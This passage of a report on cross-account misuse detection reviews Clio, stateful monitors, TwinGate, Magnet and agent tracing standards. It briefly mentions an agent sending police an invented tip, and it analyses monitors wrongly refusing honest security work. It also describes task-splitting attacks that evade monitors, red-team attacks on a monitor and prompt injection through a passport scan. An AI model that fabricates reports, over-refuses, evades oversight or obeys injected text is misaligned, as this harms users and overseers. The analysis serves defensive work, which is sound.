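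Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it announced a pilot that lets outside researchers use it to study how people use Claude. Outside testers hired to check its privacy couldn't identify any users. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that someone who adds conversations to the pool can make the descriptions reveal details of another person's conversation. The attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of the synthetic medical cases. Similar manipulation could also be a problem for misuse investigations, because the suspects write much of the text that the models summarise.

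*Urania* (2025) proposes a similar method with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one conversation hardly changes the results. This guarantee is useful for published research, but it makes the method unsuitable for tracing a cluster to particular accounts.

### Volume and purpose

Clustering suits the copying campaigns well because their accounts sent huge numbers of similar requests. It would probably have worked less well on GTG-1002, whose tasks would have been clustered with those of honest security testers. Both kinds of work concern the same subject, and the group differed in having no permission. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intends. The speed of the requests may have helped draw attention to the group, but automated security testing is fast too, so somebody still had to judge what the work was for.

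A method that Anthropic uses alongside Clio is better suited to that judgement. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) have a model summarize each interaction in a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, citing examples for a person to check. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Reading hundreds of such requests together can show which. Human raters found 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to judge harm.

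These summaries can't reveal a plan split between accounts until the provider has connected the accounts. Sumers and colleagues were extending the method to cyberattacks in early 2025, but Anthropic hasn't said whether the method helped detect GTG-1002. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that orchestration, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from the rest. It has expanded its activation probes to look for the behaviour it found.

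High volume doesn't always reveal copying either. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using a network of 5,380 accounts, and kept some of the answers for training. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, and the requests were as varied as ordinary use because they came from ordinary users. In a case like this, the content reveals little, so the provider has to rely more on payment, network and metadata signals.

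Even a large number of conversations may not reveal their purpose. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 false profiles on dating apps. Over two weeks, the profiles sent about 2.4 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 people, who believed the profiles were human. The studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed the deception. But the studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and its developer documents described a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the apps. Connecting the chats to this programming work would reveal far more than reading more chats. The studio also gave some tasks to other companies' models, so Anthropic's records covered only part of the operation.

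### When the link is wrong

A network address is an especially weak reason to connect accounts, because many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address, usually without their knowledge. Giotsas and Fayed (2025), in *One IP address, many users*, studied this at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Websites restricted traffic from these shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses, even though bots made up a smaller share of it on average (7% against 13%). This affects customers in Africa and parts of Asia most, because providers there have fewer addresses for their customers. Cloudflare trained a classifier that recognises shared addresses with 98% accuracy, and an AI company could use something similar to decide when to give an address little weight.

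Adding more signals prevents fewer false links than it seems to, because the signals may not be independent. Suppose two random honest accounts have a 1% chance of matching on each of address, payment method and working hours. If the three signals were independent, one pair in a million would match on all of them. But colleagues in one office may well match on all three. If one pair in 10,000 are colleagues who do, the real rate is about 100 times higher. Among a million accounts, that means about 50 million false links instead of 500,000.

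Even when an account is correctly linked to a campaign, its owner may be innocent. Anthropic says that the networks behind the copying often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies, so banning those accounts punishes the victims of the theft.

In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at a company called Belo at once. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that access returned after 15 hours and that Belo could appeal only through a web form. In the notice, quoted by NDTV, Anthropic said staff had reviewed the automated signals before the ban. Belo's Patricio Molina called it a false positive. Neither outlet reports an explanation from Anthropic, and the cause may have been one employee's activity rather than a mistaken link between accounts. A mistaken ban does more harm when it covers a whole organisation.

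Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of bans and appeals for the first half of 2026. The table also includes Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025, and those for the first half of 2025 from *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
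| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. We can't tell from the figures how many bans were wrong, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If all the bans that weren't appealed were correct, about 42,000 bans were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million, though innocent people are probably more likely to appeal.

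Anthropic doesn't break these figures down by cause, so outsiders can't tell from them how many people lost an account because of a false link. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions action against accounts, but its overview gives no error rates. Outsiders could better judge whether the linking is reliable if Anthropic published the number of bans based mainly on links to other accounts and the share of those bans that were overturned.

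A provider can also reduce the harm by responding to a suspected link with a milder measure than a ban. Anthropic now requires some users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail, so an honest user can keep the account by passing. The check is less fair to people who lack accepted documents or have a good reason to stay anonymous, and it may not stop networks that already use false identities.

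## A monitor that gathers evidence across accounts

Clio groups conversations in batches and leaves decisions to investigators. To stop an attack that is under way, a provider has to compare each request with earlier ones from other accounts before the model answers. In May 2026, researchers published a monitor that does this and tested it on hacking tasks split between many AI agents. The monitor is stateful, meaning it keeps information from earlier requests, and online, meaning it works on requests as they arrive.

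### How suspicion adds up

The monitor handles each request in up to five steps.

1. A scorer reads the request in its own context and estimates how suspicious it is.
2. An embedding model turns the request into a list of numbers, as in Clio.
3. The monitor compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster and matches the request to the nearest one.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, the monitor stores its score, a session identifier and an excerpt of the text in that cluster.
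5. If the request's own score passes one threshold, or the evidence in the cluster passes another, a language model reviews the cluster and decides whether to allow the request.

The language model receives a summary of the cluster and the stored excerpts, sorted from most to least suspicious, with duplicates removed. Its instructions are to give much more weight to offensive steps that recur across sessions than to repetition within one session, and not to refuse merely because a request mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises. According to the same instructions, however, the policy is deliberately strict and can block legitimate defensive work.

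The thresholds and scores in this example are invented. The monitor stores any request that scores at least 0.3 and reviews any single request that scores at least 0.8. It also reviews a cluster when its stored scores add up to at least 1.5.

| Request | Account | Score | Total stored in the cluster | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.35 | 0.35 | no |
| 2 | B | 0.40 | 0.75 | no |
| 3 | C | 0.20 | 0.75 | no |
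| 4 | D | 0.45 | 1.20 | no |
| 5 | E | 0.38 | 1.58 | yes |

No request scores close to 0.8, so a monitor that judged each one alone with that threshold would let all five through. The fifth request takes the total past 1.5, and the language model then reads the four stored excerpts together. It may still decide that they are harmless. Lowering the single-request threshold to 0.35 would also send these four requests to the language model, but it would send every harmless request that scored as high too, and the model would see each one on its own.

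Adding up moderate scores can work because the likelihood ratios of independent scores multiply. Suppose a moderate score is ten times as likely for a request from an attack as for a harmless one. If one project in 100,000 is an attack, a single such score raises the odds only to one in 10,000. Four independent scores from the same project have a combined ratio of 10,000, which raises the odds to one in ten. But this calculation is valid only if the four requests belong to one project, and the only evidence for that is that their embeddings are close together.

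### The cost per request

Let $d$ be the number of values in an embedding, $N$ the number of past transcripts and $M$ the number of clusters in use. Matching a request to the nearest cluster takes computation proportional to $dM$. The table compares this with two more thorough methods for an illustrative service with $d = 1{,}000$, $N = 10$ million and $M = 10{,}000$.

| Method | Growth | Arithmetic operations per request |
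|---|---|---|
| Compare with each cluster's centre | $O(dM)$ | 20 million |
| Compare with every past transcript | $O(dN)$ | 20 billion |
| Compare all pairs and cluster again | $O(dN^2)$ | about $10^{17}$ |

Matching a request to a cluster takes about 1/800 of the computing that an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs to read one token. Reclustering everything for each request would take as much computing as that monitor needs to read about six million tokens.

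Searching 10 million transcripts takes about as much computation as reading one token, so the middle option is more practical than it looks. But the computation and memory it needs grow every day. At two bytes per value, each day's 10 million embeddings take up 20 gigabytes, and a year's take up more than seven terabytes. Clustering avoids this as long as the number of clusters grows much more slowly than the traffic. In the researchers' tests, the computation needed for matching and the amount of stored data both rose roughly in proportion to the number of clusters.

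The language model uses most of the remaining compute. The researchers report a negligible added delay for about 99% of user traffic, because most requests get only the scoring and matching. If the other 1% each triggered a language-model review of 20 excerpts, and each excerpt took as much compute to read as a whole request, the reviews would use a fifth as much compute as having the model read every request once. Reviewing groups therefore takes more compute than one might expect from the 1% figure, although shorter excerpts reduce the amount.

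### Results on simulated traffic

The researchers first built the kind of attack they wanted to detect, in which a supervising agent divides a hacking task among worker agents and gives each one too little context to see what the work is for. An ordinary monitor that scored one agent's context at a time caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack.

Splitting the work also let a weak model solve harder tasks by passing pieces to a stronger one. On ten hard practice tasks, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none by itself and between 20% and 40% with help from GPT-5.2. GLM-5, a stronger open model, solved 90% by itself, so help could add little. A provider's monitor is therefore most useful against attackers whose own models can't do the work alone, and there will probably be fewer such attackers as open models improve.

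The researchers tested the monitors by mixing attacks into simulated traffic, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The table reports recall per campaign (all the activity serving one attack) and the false positive rate per conversation.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
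| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, lower threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary, lower threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Keeping evidence from other conversations helped. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the stateful monitor missed about a quarter fewer campaigns than the ordinary one. When both monitors caught 85% of campaigns, the stateful one flagged fewer than half as many harmless conversations.

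The stateful monitor also caught campaigns sooner. The researchers counted the harmful steps an attacker completed before the monitor flagged one. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the count was 37.2 steps for the ordinary monitor and 25.4 for the stateful one. At that ratio, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary monitor. The researchers scored a missed campaign as if the monitor had caught it at the end, so some of the improvement in steps comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than catching each one faster. Twenty-five harmful steps is still a long way into an attack, though the researchers say the monitor flagged misuse before it reached the most harmful stages.

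The monitor was worse at distinguishing attacks from harmless traffic when there was more harmless traffic. At a ratio of 10 to 1 harmless to attack traffic, it caught up to 87.2% of campaigns with a false positive rate of at most 3.09%, but at 100 to 1 it needed a rate of 4.30% to catch 85.0%. For an ordinary monitor that judges each conversation alone, adding more harmless traffic of the same kind lowers precision but doesn't change recall or the false positive rate. A stateful monitor also adds the extra traffic to its clusters, where it mixes with the evidence of an attack.

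### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. The testers could see the monitor's scores and clusters and could wipe its memory, advantages a real attacker wouldn't have.

The researchers found two weaknesses, one that delayed reviews and another that caused many false alarms, and changed the design to reduce both. The monitor caught attempts to manipulate the reviewing language model in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within a single conversation.

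The monitor was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks. A person trying to get past a safeguard tends to reuse variants of the same prompt, even after switching accounts, and these variants end up in the same clusters. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. This may be the most useful result for a provider, because repeated jailbreak attempts are probably much more common than carefully divided attacks.

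The researchers say that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the tasks, or who has a strong jailbreak, can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

### What would happen on a real service

With a false positive rate of 1.47%, the service with 10 million conversations a day would refuse about 147,000 harmless ones daily. Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused about 0.05% of exchanges, a rate roughly 30 times lower, though an exchange is a smaller unit than a conversation.

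Whether so many refusals are worthwhile depends on how many attacks they stop. Suppose each campaign consists of ten harmful conversations and both error rates stay the same at every base rate.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Campaigns per million harmless conversations | Caught by the stateful monitor | Wrongly refused conversations per campaign caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1,000 | about 658 | about 22 |
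| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | about 7 | about 2,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | about 0.7 | about 22,000 |

The ordinary monitor would do worse, with about 27,000 wrong refusals per campaign in the bottom row. But a provider is unlikely to accept either number, so the stateful monitor outperforms the ordinary one at error rates too high for either to block requests automatically across all traffic.

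These refusals would also fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles hacking. If 2% of the million conversations were about computer security and all 14,700 refusals were among them, the monitor would refuse nearly three quarters of security conversations. An attacker's requests can push a shared cluster over the threshold, so the monitor might refuse honest security testers partly because of what strangers had asked. On a service where few people discuss security, the overall refusal rate might be much lower than in the simulation.

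The bottom row is also optimistic because it assumes that recall does not fall when attacks are 1,000 times rarer than in the harder simulation. Suppose one in 1,000 harmless conversations resembles a given attack closely enough to enter the same cluster with a similar score. At 100 harmless conversations to each attack conversation, an attack of ten conversations comes with 1,000 harmless ones, so the cluster contains about one lookalike. If the language model reads the top 20 entries, it reads the whole attack. At 100,000 to 1, the same attack comes with a million harmless conversations, about 1,000 of which are lookalikes. A selection of 20 from these 1,010 entries would contain, on average, only 0.2 from the attack.

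Narrower clusters would exclude some of the lookalikes, and dropping old entries sooner would remove others. But a narrow cluster may catch only part of an attack, and dropping entries sooner helps an attacker who works slowly.

A provider could also filter the traffic by subject before clustering it. If 2% of conversations concern security and they include every part of an attack, filtering raises the share of harmful conversations from one in 100,000 to one in 2,000. That share is still 20 times lower than in the harder simulation. The filter has to select by subject rather than by apparent harm, because one that kept only harmful-looking requests would discard the innocent-looking pieces that the stateful monitor needs.

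With these error rates, the monitor seems better suited to choosing which groups to examine further than to refusing requests by itself. Reviewing 14,700 flags at five minutes each would still take 1,225 hours, so a provider would have to group the flags by cluster and send only the most suspicious groups to human reviewers.

### Searching the whole history

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that has a lower false positive rate and uses no account information or language-model judge. It compares every new request with all the earlier ones, the $O(dN)$ method, and keeps the embeddings in the memory of graphics chips to make the search fast.

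TwinGate uses two small models. The first measures a request's literal content, and if the request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate gives it the same verdict. The second is trained on examples to place the pieces of one harmful project close together, even when they concern different things, and to place harmless requests far from them. It isn't trained to place harmless requests close to each other. If the second model places a new request close enough to any earlier one, TwinGate blocks it.

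On the researchers' own test data, TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful projects while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test it stepped in, on average, at the 2.65th piece of a project, so an attacker would already have received one or two answers. Requiring two matching earlier requests instead of one lowered recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

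TwinGate's false positive rate is less impressive when compared with the online stateful monitor's in the same units. TwinGate's 0.2% is per request, while the monitor's 1.47% is per conversation. If a conversation contained seven requests and the errors were independent, a rate of 0.2% per request would wrongly flag about 1.4% of conversations. The test projects were new, but the same three language models produced the split-up projects for both training and testing, so an attacker who divides the work differently might be harder to catch.

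### Tracking what one user has obtained

A provider that already knows which sessions belong to one user doesn't need to guess the groups, but it still has to decide what to remember about each session. Giving a language model the user's whole history avoids that decision, but *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found that this works poorly on a set of attacks spread over many sessions. A model that read the full record in one call lost about half its recall when the attacks were visible only across sessions, even though the record fitted easily within its context window. A monitor that judged each session separately lost about as much.

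Azarafrooz got better results by keeping only the 50 most suspicious fragments and giving those to the same model. A language model can reuse its earlier computation only up to the first change in the text, so if each new fragment reshuffles the list, the model has to process most of it again, which raises the cost. The evidence on accuracy is preliminary, because each test set had only 54 scenarios and all the monitors used models from one company.

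A monitor that selects only the most suspicious fragments can miss one that becomes incriminating only when the user obtains something else weeks later. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, therefore track what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious each message looks. They first measured whether separate sessions weaken a model's safeguards, testing nine models on two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, in 1,080 runs. Attackers got at least half of what they needed in 18.7% of runs when they asked for everything at once, in 26% when they asked over several turns of one conversation, and in 37.4% when they used separate sessions. The effect varied by model, and splitting the work made no meaningful difference for two of the nine.

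Magnet starts from a list of capabilities that experts have written for each kind of attack. For phishing, the list might include a form that collects passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a web page. After each session, a language model reads only the AI's answers and marks which listed capabilities they provided, with a 1 for each one present and a 0 for the others. If $v_j$ is the list of marks for session $j$, the user's inventory is

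$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

where $\lor$ means that a capability counts as present if any session provided it. Suppose the three phishing items appear in that order and a user's sessions give 100, 000, 100 and 001. The inventory is then 101, or two of the three components. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen share of the components for any attack.

Harmless sessions and repeated requests leave the inventory unchanged, so a user can't dilute it with ordinary chat. Magnet doesn't use the user's stated purpose, because a false explanation is easy to write. An inventory of 200 capabilities takes up only 25 bytes per user, and the provider doesn't have to keep the text of old conversations to maintain it. The main expense is having a language model read the answers from every session.

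Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 scenarios, using the same language model for all three. One judged each session separately. The other, a version of Azarafrooz's approach, kept the 20 messages that most resembled known attacks.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most relevant messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
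| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1 score. All the percentages fit a test with 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, in which Magnet caught 126 attacks, the 20-message monitor caught 121, and the monitor that judged sessions separately caught 75. On these counts, looking across sessions helps a lot, but Magnet caught only five more attacks than the 20-message monitor, a difference that could easily be chance.

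A second test filled the history with copies of one session's messages. With 25 copies, the 20-message monitor's recall fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies took up its limited space, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. The results were uneven. The 20-message monitor had higher recall with 15 copies, at 71% against Magnet's 62%, but Magnet was more reliable with the largest numbers of copies.

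Magnet's high precision comes from a test in which half the cases were attacks. The same counts imply six false alarms among 168 harmless cases, a false positive rate of about 3.6%. If 100 of a million users were attackers, Magnet would catch about 75 of them and wrongly flag about 36,000 other users, so only about one flag in 480 would be correct. Six false alarms are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but even a rate several times lower would produce too many false flags for the reviewers to handle.

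Real users may also trigger more false alarms over time, because the inventory never shrinks. Suppose each of a web developer's sessions has a 1% chance of providing each of three capabilities on the phishing list, all of which have ordinary uses. The chance that the developer's inventory contains all three is less than one in 1,000 after ten sessions, about 25% after 100, and about 86% after 300. Isak and Dressman found that extra harmless sessions did little to Magnet's accuracy, but the harmless conversations in their test set came from a general collection of ChatGPT use, and a professional who regularly builds login pages is a harder case. Deleting old entries would protect such users, but it would also let a patient attacker start again.

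Magnet also recognises only attacks that experts have already broken down into components. It assumes that the attacker uses one account, which Isak and Dressman acknowledge as a limitation.

### When nothing links the accounts

A provider could keep one inventory for all the accounts it believes belong to the same person. This would extend Magnet to attacks spread over several accounts, but wrongly linking accounts would do more damage than usual. If the provider linked 50 programmers because their office shares an internet address, they would soon fill their joint inventory, even though none of them had collected all the parts of an attack.

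Better analysis of the requests can't always fix this. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) proves that a monitor cannot tell one actor from several independent users if its evidence is the same in both cases. The paper suggests that providers look for evidence outside the requests, such as reliable identity links and payment records, or make new identities costly and limit how fast each can be used.

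The earlier monitors are still useful despite the proof, because real attackers often leave the evidence it assumes is missing. The testers who attacked the online stateful monitor reused their prompts across accounts, and the companies that copied Claude shared payment methods and network addresses. A provider can also make such evidence harder to avoid. If verifying an account takes $20 worth of money or effort, an honest user spends that once, while someone who needs 500 accounts spends $10,000 and has to verify new accounts after each round of bans. That would probably deter a petty fraudster more than a state or a large company.

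## Agents whose records are split between companies

A provider can compare accounts only within its own records. A business that sets up agents often buys the model, the computing and the tools from different companies, which keep separate records. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. The records of a single client's application are split between several companies that don't share them.

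### One application, several sets of records

Suppose someone applies for a bank account. The bank's coordinating agent opens a task and divides it among three other agents. An identity agent sends a scan of the applicant's passport to a checking service, a credit agent requests a history from a credit bureau, and a compliance agent searches another supplier's list of sanctioned people. All four agents run on a cloud company's machines, and at each step they send text to a model provider, whose model chooses the next action.

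| Company | Records it could hold | Problems it could notice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, answers, times and the bank's account details | A stolen access key, or a request for help with an obvious crime |
| Cloud host | Machines used, computing and network connections | An agent's machine contacting an unfamiliar address |
| Each tool supplier | Requests to its own service, and its replies | An unusual number of searches by one customer |
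| Bank | The application, the agents' instructions, whatever its software logged, and the decision | An approval despite a failed check |

AI providers already need some of these records to bill their customers, as Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’*.

Now suppose the passport scan contains hidden instructions for the agent to look up other people's credit histories and send them to an outside address. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a similar attack, in which hidden text on a web page sent Comet, Perplexity's browsing agent, to a user's banking site to steal login details. In the bank's case, the credit bureau would see requests from a regular customer, and the cloud host would see an outgoing connection that might be normal. The model provider would have the hidden text but wouldn't know whose histories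 the bank had a reason to request. Unless the bank had logged the lookups itself, an investigator would have to compare the bank's list of applicants with the bureau's list of requests to find the requests with no matching application.

Other failures leave nothing suspicious in either company's log. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, that two companies' agents can interpret the same field differently. The checking service might mark a passport "verified" because the document is genuine, while the bank's agent takes this to mean that the passport belongs to the applicant.

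Records can be hard to join even within one company. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a lender whose credit agent records an applicant's debt payments as 32% of income, while its income agent later puts them at about 35%. Nothing in the logs connects the two figures. No log shows that an agent used a protected characteristic, but an examiner can't reconstruct the decision well enough to rule this out. The lender then has to file quarterly compliance reports for two years.

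### How much there is to keep

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that if the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call, the cost of keeping and processing the data would become impractical. A rough estimate suggests that processing is the larger problem. Assume that the bank handles 5,000 applications a day, with four agents taking 25 steps each, and that it keeps 40 kilobytes of text per step for five years. The total is

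$$5{,}000 \times 4 \times 25 \times 40\text{ kB} \times 1{,}825\text{ days} \approx 36.5\text{ TB}.$$

Most of that is repetition, because an agent usually resends its earlier work to the model at every step. If each step adds 800 tokens, the average step in a 25-step run sends about 10,000 tokens, or roughly 40 kilobytes. Storing only the new text takes about a thirteenth of the space.

| What the bank keeps for five years | Storage | What it loses |
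|---|---|---|
| Full text of every step | 36.5 TB | nothing |
| Full text without the repeats | 2.9 TB | nothing |
| A 500-byte summary of each step | 0.46 TB | what the agents read and wrote |
| Summaries, plus the full text of flagged tasks | 0.56 TB | the text of cases that the monitor missed |

The bottom row applies if a monitor flags 2% of tasks and the bank holds all the text for 30 days while it waits for flags. Passport scans, at two megabytes each, would add about 18 terabytes to every row, though a bank would probably keep those anyway.

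At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, even the storage in the top row would cost only about $730 a month by the end of the five years. Having a model read all the new text once, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, would cost about $12,000 a month, about 200 times as much as storing that text. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, warned in 2025 that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. Storage costs would matter more to a bank that used agents for millions of tasks a day, but removing the repeats would still save most of that money.

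For a bank of this size, then, privacy is the better reason to keep less. Summaries would show that an agent requested a history for someone who had never applied, but they would omit the hidden text that caused the request, so the bank might not learn how the attack worked.

Keeping the full text of flagged tasks fixes this only if the flag comes in time. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its agents had sent the police an invented tip, and by then a transcript kept for only 30 days would have been deleted. The bank could also keep a random 1% of tasks in full, which would take only about 30 gigabytes and provide examples of what the monitor misses.

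Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the level of detail in monitoring to the risk, so that an agent checking loan applications is monitored more closely than one summarising meetings. But the companies involved in a task need compatible rules. If a bank keeps its records for five years and a credit bureau deletes its own after 30 days, an investigator can compare the two sets only during those first 30 days.

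### Following a task between systems

The idea of shared ways to observe agents goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which proposed identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and activity logs kept by both the companies that run agents and those that supply tools. Engineers already had a way to connect such logs, because large websites have long needed to follow one request through many machines.

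When a task begins, the bank's software creates a random trace identifier. Each step gets its own identifier and a record of which step caused it. When an agent calls an outside service, it sends the trace and step identifiers with the request, and the service records them in its own log. The identifiers below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Step | Who records it | Trace | Step identifier | Caused by |
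|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the application | Bank | 7f3a | 01 | |
| Ask the model what to do | Bank | 7f3a | 02 | 01 |
| Request a credit history | Bank | 7f3a | 03 | 01 |
| Look up the history | Credit bureau | 7f3a | 04 | 03 |

An investigator with both logs can search for 7f3a and put the steps in order without comparing names or times. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, publishes a common format for passing these identifiers between companies. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, recommends that the identifiers point to protected storage rather than contain sensitive data.

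Until recently, traces often broke where an agent called a tool. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Greptime, a database company, explains in *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) that the agent and the tool's server used to create separate, unlinked traces. Under newer conventions, the server's record appears beneath the agent's request if both sides pass on the trace identifier.

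The web standard also lets the caller indicate that it may be recording a task. This matters if companies keep only a sample of tasks. If four companies each kept a random 1% of tasks independently, the chance that all four kept a given task would be one in 100 million. If they all followed the bank's choice, the chance would be one in 100.

Many systems still don't pass the identifier on. *ExecWeave* (2026), which describes a system for recording what agents do, treats matches made without a shared identifier as weaker evidence. A trace also doesn't show who authorised the work. If a bank officer asks an agent to check a client now and again next week, that one instruction produces two traces. An overnight job may handle many officers' instructions in a single trace. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore gives each delegated task a second identifier.

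Companies may also disagree about what happened, or change their records after an incident. Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign its part of the log, using a secret key to add a mark that others can verify. The signature doesn't prove that an action took place, but it stops the company from later denying what it recorded. To make changes detectable, a company can also store a fingerprint with each record,

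$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the new record, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint and $H$ is a function that gives a completely different result if either changes. Altering an old record then changes every later fingerprint. The company could recalculate them all, so it also has to give the latest fingerprint to somebody else at regular intervals.

### Identifying the agent

A trace follows one task, but an investigator may need to know what else the same agent did. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains why existing identifiers aren't enough. An access token works for one service, so it can't connect an agent's activity at a credit bureau with its activity at a sanctions database. It also can't connect an agent with the helpers it creates. Network addresses change, and many users may share one.

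Chan and colleagues propose giving each running agent a unique identifier, with cryptography to stop others from copying it. The identifier could link to information about the agent's permissions and the person or company responsible for it. The responsible party's name needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when there was good reason, much as an internet provider can identify a customer for a criminal investigation.

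*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent to the account running it without requiring every agent to register. An investigator places a distinctive marker in text the agent will read, and the company that supplies the agent's model searches its traffic for that marker. Simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. For agents whose owners are trying to hide, the researchers encode the marker in the meaning of the text so that it survives paraphrasing. The method depends on the supplier's cooperation and can't trace an agent that runs entirely on its owner's machines.

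### What companies had adopted by late 2026

The most developed common log format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets conventions for recording what software does. Its generative AI working group started in April 2024 and has defined standard fields for model calls, agents, tools and token counts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had the status "Development". The conventions for MCP are at the same stage, and TrueFoundry, which sells tools for running AI, cautions that not every MCP system produces these records yet. Companies are using the format anyway, and Greptime lists the monitoring company Datadog among the early adopters.

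By default, logs in this format leave out the text of prompts and answers. For sensitive or high-volume systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the trace. With this setup, the bank could let engineers see how long a credit check took without letting them read the applicant's history.

Payment companies have made the most visible progress on identification. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that it lets the shop, the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made a purchase. Visa and Stripe have launched similar services. These schemes cover payments, where the companies already share a network and rules for disputes. For agents in general, Reid and colleagues found that suppliers' identity systems may not work together and that no institution is clearly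 responsible for connecting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

### Records that never exist or never meet

Some business customers pay for a service that keeps none of their data. Chan and colleagues found such terms at several cloud providers in 2024, though Google still kept logs for 72 hours. The provider can still check each request as it arrives and block it. But it can't search last month's traffic after a warning from another company, and its monitors can't accumulate evidence over weeks. If the contract allowed it, a provider could keep only trace identifiers and the results of its checks, which reveal far less about a customer's business.

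Customers have good reasons to want these terms. The bank's prompts contain other people's financial details, and a manufacturer's might reveal an unreleased product. Javadi and colleagues add that providers may not want to monitor either, because doing so could increase their legal liability.

Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware avoids the model provider. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for very large deployments and that tool suppliers could refuse agents without identifiers. A credit bureau could enforce this rule easily because it already knows its customers. Enforcement would be harder on an ordinary website, since an agent can use the site the way a person does. Neither measure helps much against a small group of agents that writes malicious software on a private machine.

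A user can also divide work among several providers, as the Chinese dating-app studio did. The providers can't match traces the way the bank and the credit bureau could, because the user starts a new task with each one and has no reason to pass an identifier between them. The providers would instead have to compare payment details, network addresses or the content of the work, which is much more intrusive.

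### Sharing warnings

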